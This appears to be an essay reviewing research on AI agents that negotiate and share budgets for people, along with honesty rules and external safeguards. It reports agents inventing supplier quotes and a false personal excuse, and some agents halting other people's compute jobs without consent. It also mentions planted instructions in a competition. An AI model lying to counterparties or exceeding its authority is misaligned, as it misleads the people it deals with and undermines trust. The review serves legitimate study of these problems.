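People often have to share something in groups, and each member may soon have an agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves everyone with a team of agents that each serve one person, using 77 scenarios in which requests compete but leave room for compromise.

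In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, while a single agent reached 64%. In another setting, a group arranges a food order or a booking, and one person has a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others pay less. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams.

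In the computing setting, agents that left other people's jobs alone seem to have done badly because none of them took responsibility for ranking the jobs. Adding a lead agent to the Claude teams improved the results at every team size. Greed doesn't explain the poor results, since runs in which agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without such interference. GPT and Qwen agents interfered about four to seven times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

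These results show that considerate agents can still waste much of what they have to share. The agents weren't haggling over a price, so we can't infer who would win a negotiation.

### Honesty is different from giving money away

Someone who uses a model to sell a bicycle may want the highest price they can get, and there is a good case for the model to seek it. A human broker who accepted $70 out of sympathy when $90 was available would let the client down. The buyer can look after their own interests, perhaps with another agent, and a seller who wants to be generous can tell the model so.

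On the other hand, the buyer pays the extra $20, so the public gains nothing from tougher haggling. It loses when the haggling involves lies or when deals fail that would have benefited both sides. The buyer may also have a weaker model and, as in Project Deal, not know that it cost them money. These are better arguments for honesty than for equal shares, because a buyer can turn down a high price but has little defense against an invented rival bid.

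Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes much the same distinction. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation", but without representing that party's interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone", and rules out even white lies, though Claude may keep its opinions to itself. These rules don't require a Claude model selling the bicycle to seek an equal split. It may ask for $95, refuse $70 and presumably keep its $40 limit secret, but it may not invent another buyer.

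"Considerate" is harder to apply. If a buyer misreads their own budget and offers more than they can afford, the passage doesn't settle whether Claude should point out the mistake or accept the offer.

The rules are stricter when the counterparty is also the user, as in a shop where customers type to the model. In a conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to lean toward the business that deployed it, but not to deceive customers, manipulate them with false urgency, or withhold information "in ways that damage their interests". Anthropic probably doesn't mean that last rule to cover the shop's lowest price, because then no shop could bargain. But read literally, it could, since a customer who doesn't know that price might pay more. This ambiguity shows how easily a model could mistake the customer for the person it is supposed to help, which may be part of what went wrong in Project Vend.

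OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the service, then the user's instructions. It gives no authority to instructions in quoted text or tool outputs. A shop's pricing rules therefore outrank a customer's request for a discount, and an instruction from the counterparty's agent has no authority if it arrives through a tool. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to treat instructions in such material as information. These rules should help against planted instructions like the ones in the MIT competition, but the model still has to decide whether to accept an offer of $60, because an offer isn't an instruction.

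Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Claude Opus 4.6 invented supplier quotes in its simulated shop. Even in Project Deal, a Claude agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog claimed to be busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a human.

Honesty may also benefit a model's principals in the long run. Anthropic argues that Claude deals with so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where one lie can damage trust in later conversations. A private seller who lies about a rival bid may never meet the buyer again, but a model will deal with thousands of other buyers. If buyers learned that a certain model never invents bids, they would believe it when it reported a real one. Nobody seems to have measured how much principals would gain from this.

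### Limits and checks outside the model

The simplest safeguard is a reservation price that the model can't override. Stating one in the prompt isn't enough for weak models, as the loss-making contracts show. A separate program can read the final terms and block any sale below $40. This check costs almost nothing to run, and charm and insults have no effect on it. But it doesn't stop the model from accepting a poor price above the limit, such as $45.

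The principal can also set the limit above their true reservation price. Suppose a seller's true reservation price for a bicycle is $40, buyers' own limits are spread evenly between $40 and $100, and buyers always bargain the model down to its limit. With a limit of $50, five out of six buyers purchase and the seller gains $8.33 per buyer on average. With a limit of $70, only half of them purchase, but the average gain rises to $15. Any higher limit reduces the seller's average gain because too many sales are lost. However, raising the limit from $40 to $70 reduces the average surplus per buyer, counting both sides, from $30 to $22.50, because buyers who value the bicycle between $40 and $70 go without it.

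If a contract covers more than price, its other terms need checking too. A buyer might agree to pay $95 but add a costly repair clause. A program can catch this only if someone has given it a value for the clause, so a person should review unfamiliar terms before the model accepts. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, but they deliberately left such safeguards out of their experiments, so their results show how serious the problem is without testing how well a check would solve it.

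Albayaydh and Zhao tested a program that checks each message against the rules of bargaining before the other side receives it. Outcomes varied less with this check, in a test of two models with 30 negotiations per condition. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because an offer can follow all the rules and still be poor.

The group bookings give better evidence for checks in software. Agents often paid before reading the others' messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and orders unchanged, Opus 5 teams honored the special request 45.5% of the time. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%. Written rules against paying early and overriding others also helped, but agents still overrode one another. In a different setting, where agents booked urgent clinic appointments, clearer rules alone raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5%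 to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

Having an ordinary program calculate the expected revenue and give the model the result would help with mistakes like the $2,300 contract. This should prevent losses, but there is little reason to expect it to increase the model's share of the surplus. When Liang and Xu gave GPT-5.2 more room to reason, it closed deals faster, but the division didn't change significantly. Singh's recommender also relies on calculation. It steers its proposals toward results that both sides prefer to no deal, and succeeds at least 99.7% of the time, but it is a neutral adviser and doesn't bargain for either side.

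Another option is to let agents exchange only numbers, which leaves no room for flattery, hard-luck stories or insults. In Liang and Xu's experiments, this lowered the agreement rate from 98.9% to 96.4%. It raised GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer from 42% to 51% but made no detectable difference for five of the nine models. A firm would therefore have to test it with its own model.

Each agent's patience, as stated in the prompt, had the strongest influence on the division. When waiting was moderately costly for the principal, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt overstated the seller's patience. But the prompts also gave the buyer this overstated figure. A principal who did this in practice would profit from a false impression, even if the agent wrote nothing false.

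### Deflecting threats

A price limit does not help if the other side threatens harm. One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative ads unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to treat the rival burning that $100 as exactly as bad as the ads. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

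This only reduces the damage when bargaining fails, and doesn't make Bob's agent any tougher. It works only if the rival believes that the agent has the extra goal. The rival also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent gives in to the harmful one a little less often.

Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 written scenarios to test whether models react to a harmless threat in the same way as to an ordinary one. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning the model or using a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model detects the harmless threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, where it can't see that the original threat was harmless. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on other behavior. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, and written scenarios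 can't show whether a real rival would trust the arrangement.

Surrogate goals also don't help against most of the pressure in ordinary sales, because a buyer who threatens to walk away is only threatening not to buy.

### Testing again after each update

A principal who has tested a model can't rely on the result for long, because cooperation rates can change sharply from one version to the next. Liang and Xu found the same broad patterns across roughly three generations of models, but they expect the exact shares, error rates and rankings to change and advise rechecking them whenever a provider updates its models.

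Testing a model against itself is not enough. Gemini 3 Pro divided the surplus almost evenly with its own copies, but took 67% of it when buying from the other two flagship models. A useful test would repeat the same scripted offers from an ordinary, a stubborn and a friendly counterparty after every update to the model, and record failed deals and false statements as well as prices. Even this test would miss changes to the counterparty's model, which can happen without notice.

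### Who pays when a default fails

If a seller's model concedes too much, the seller loses money and the buyer gains the same amount. Selling the bicycle for $45 when $70 was possible moves $25 from seller to buyer without changing their combined gain from the sale.

If the principal trains a model to concede less, the counterparty may lose money instead. One seller trained on profit got prices that were, on average, higher than the purchase was worth to the buyer. A human buyer has no program checking their limit and may be satisfied even after overpaying. Anthropic says the legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Ordinary laws against fraud presumably still apply, but responsibility is hard to assign when the principal asked only for profit, the developer trained the model and another company wrote the prompt.

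Failed deals and wasted shared budgets are losses to the whole market, since they leave people worse off without making anyone else richer. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents on a common model all received the same traffic warning and kept avoiding the road that had been less crowded, even though they had long journeys on the other one.

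Sellers who use the same model could have a similar problem. A buyer who finds a story that gets $25 off one bicycle can try it on every other seller using that model. Each seller would see only one disappointing sale, so the developer or the marketplace would probably have to notice the pattern.
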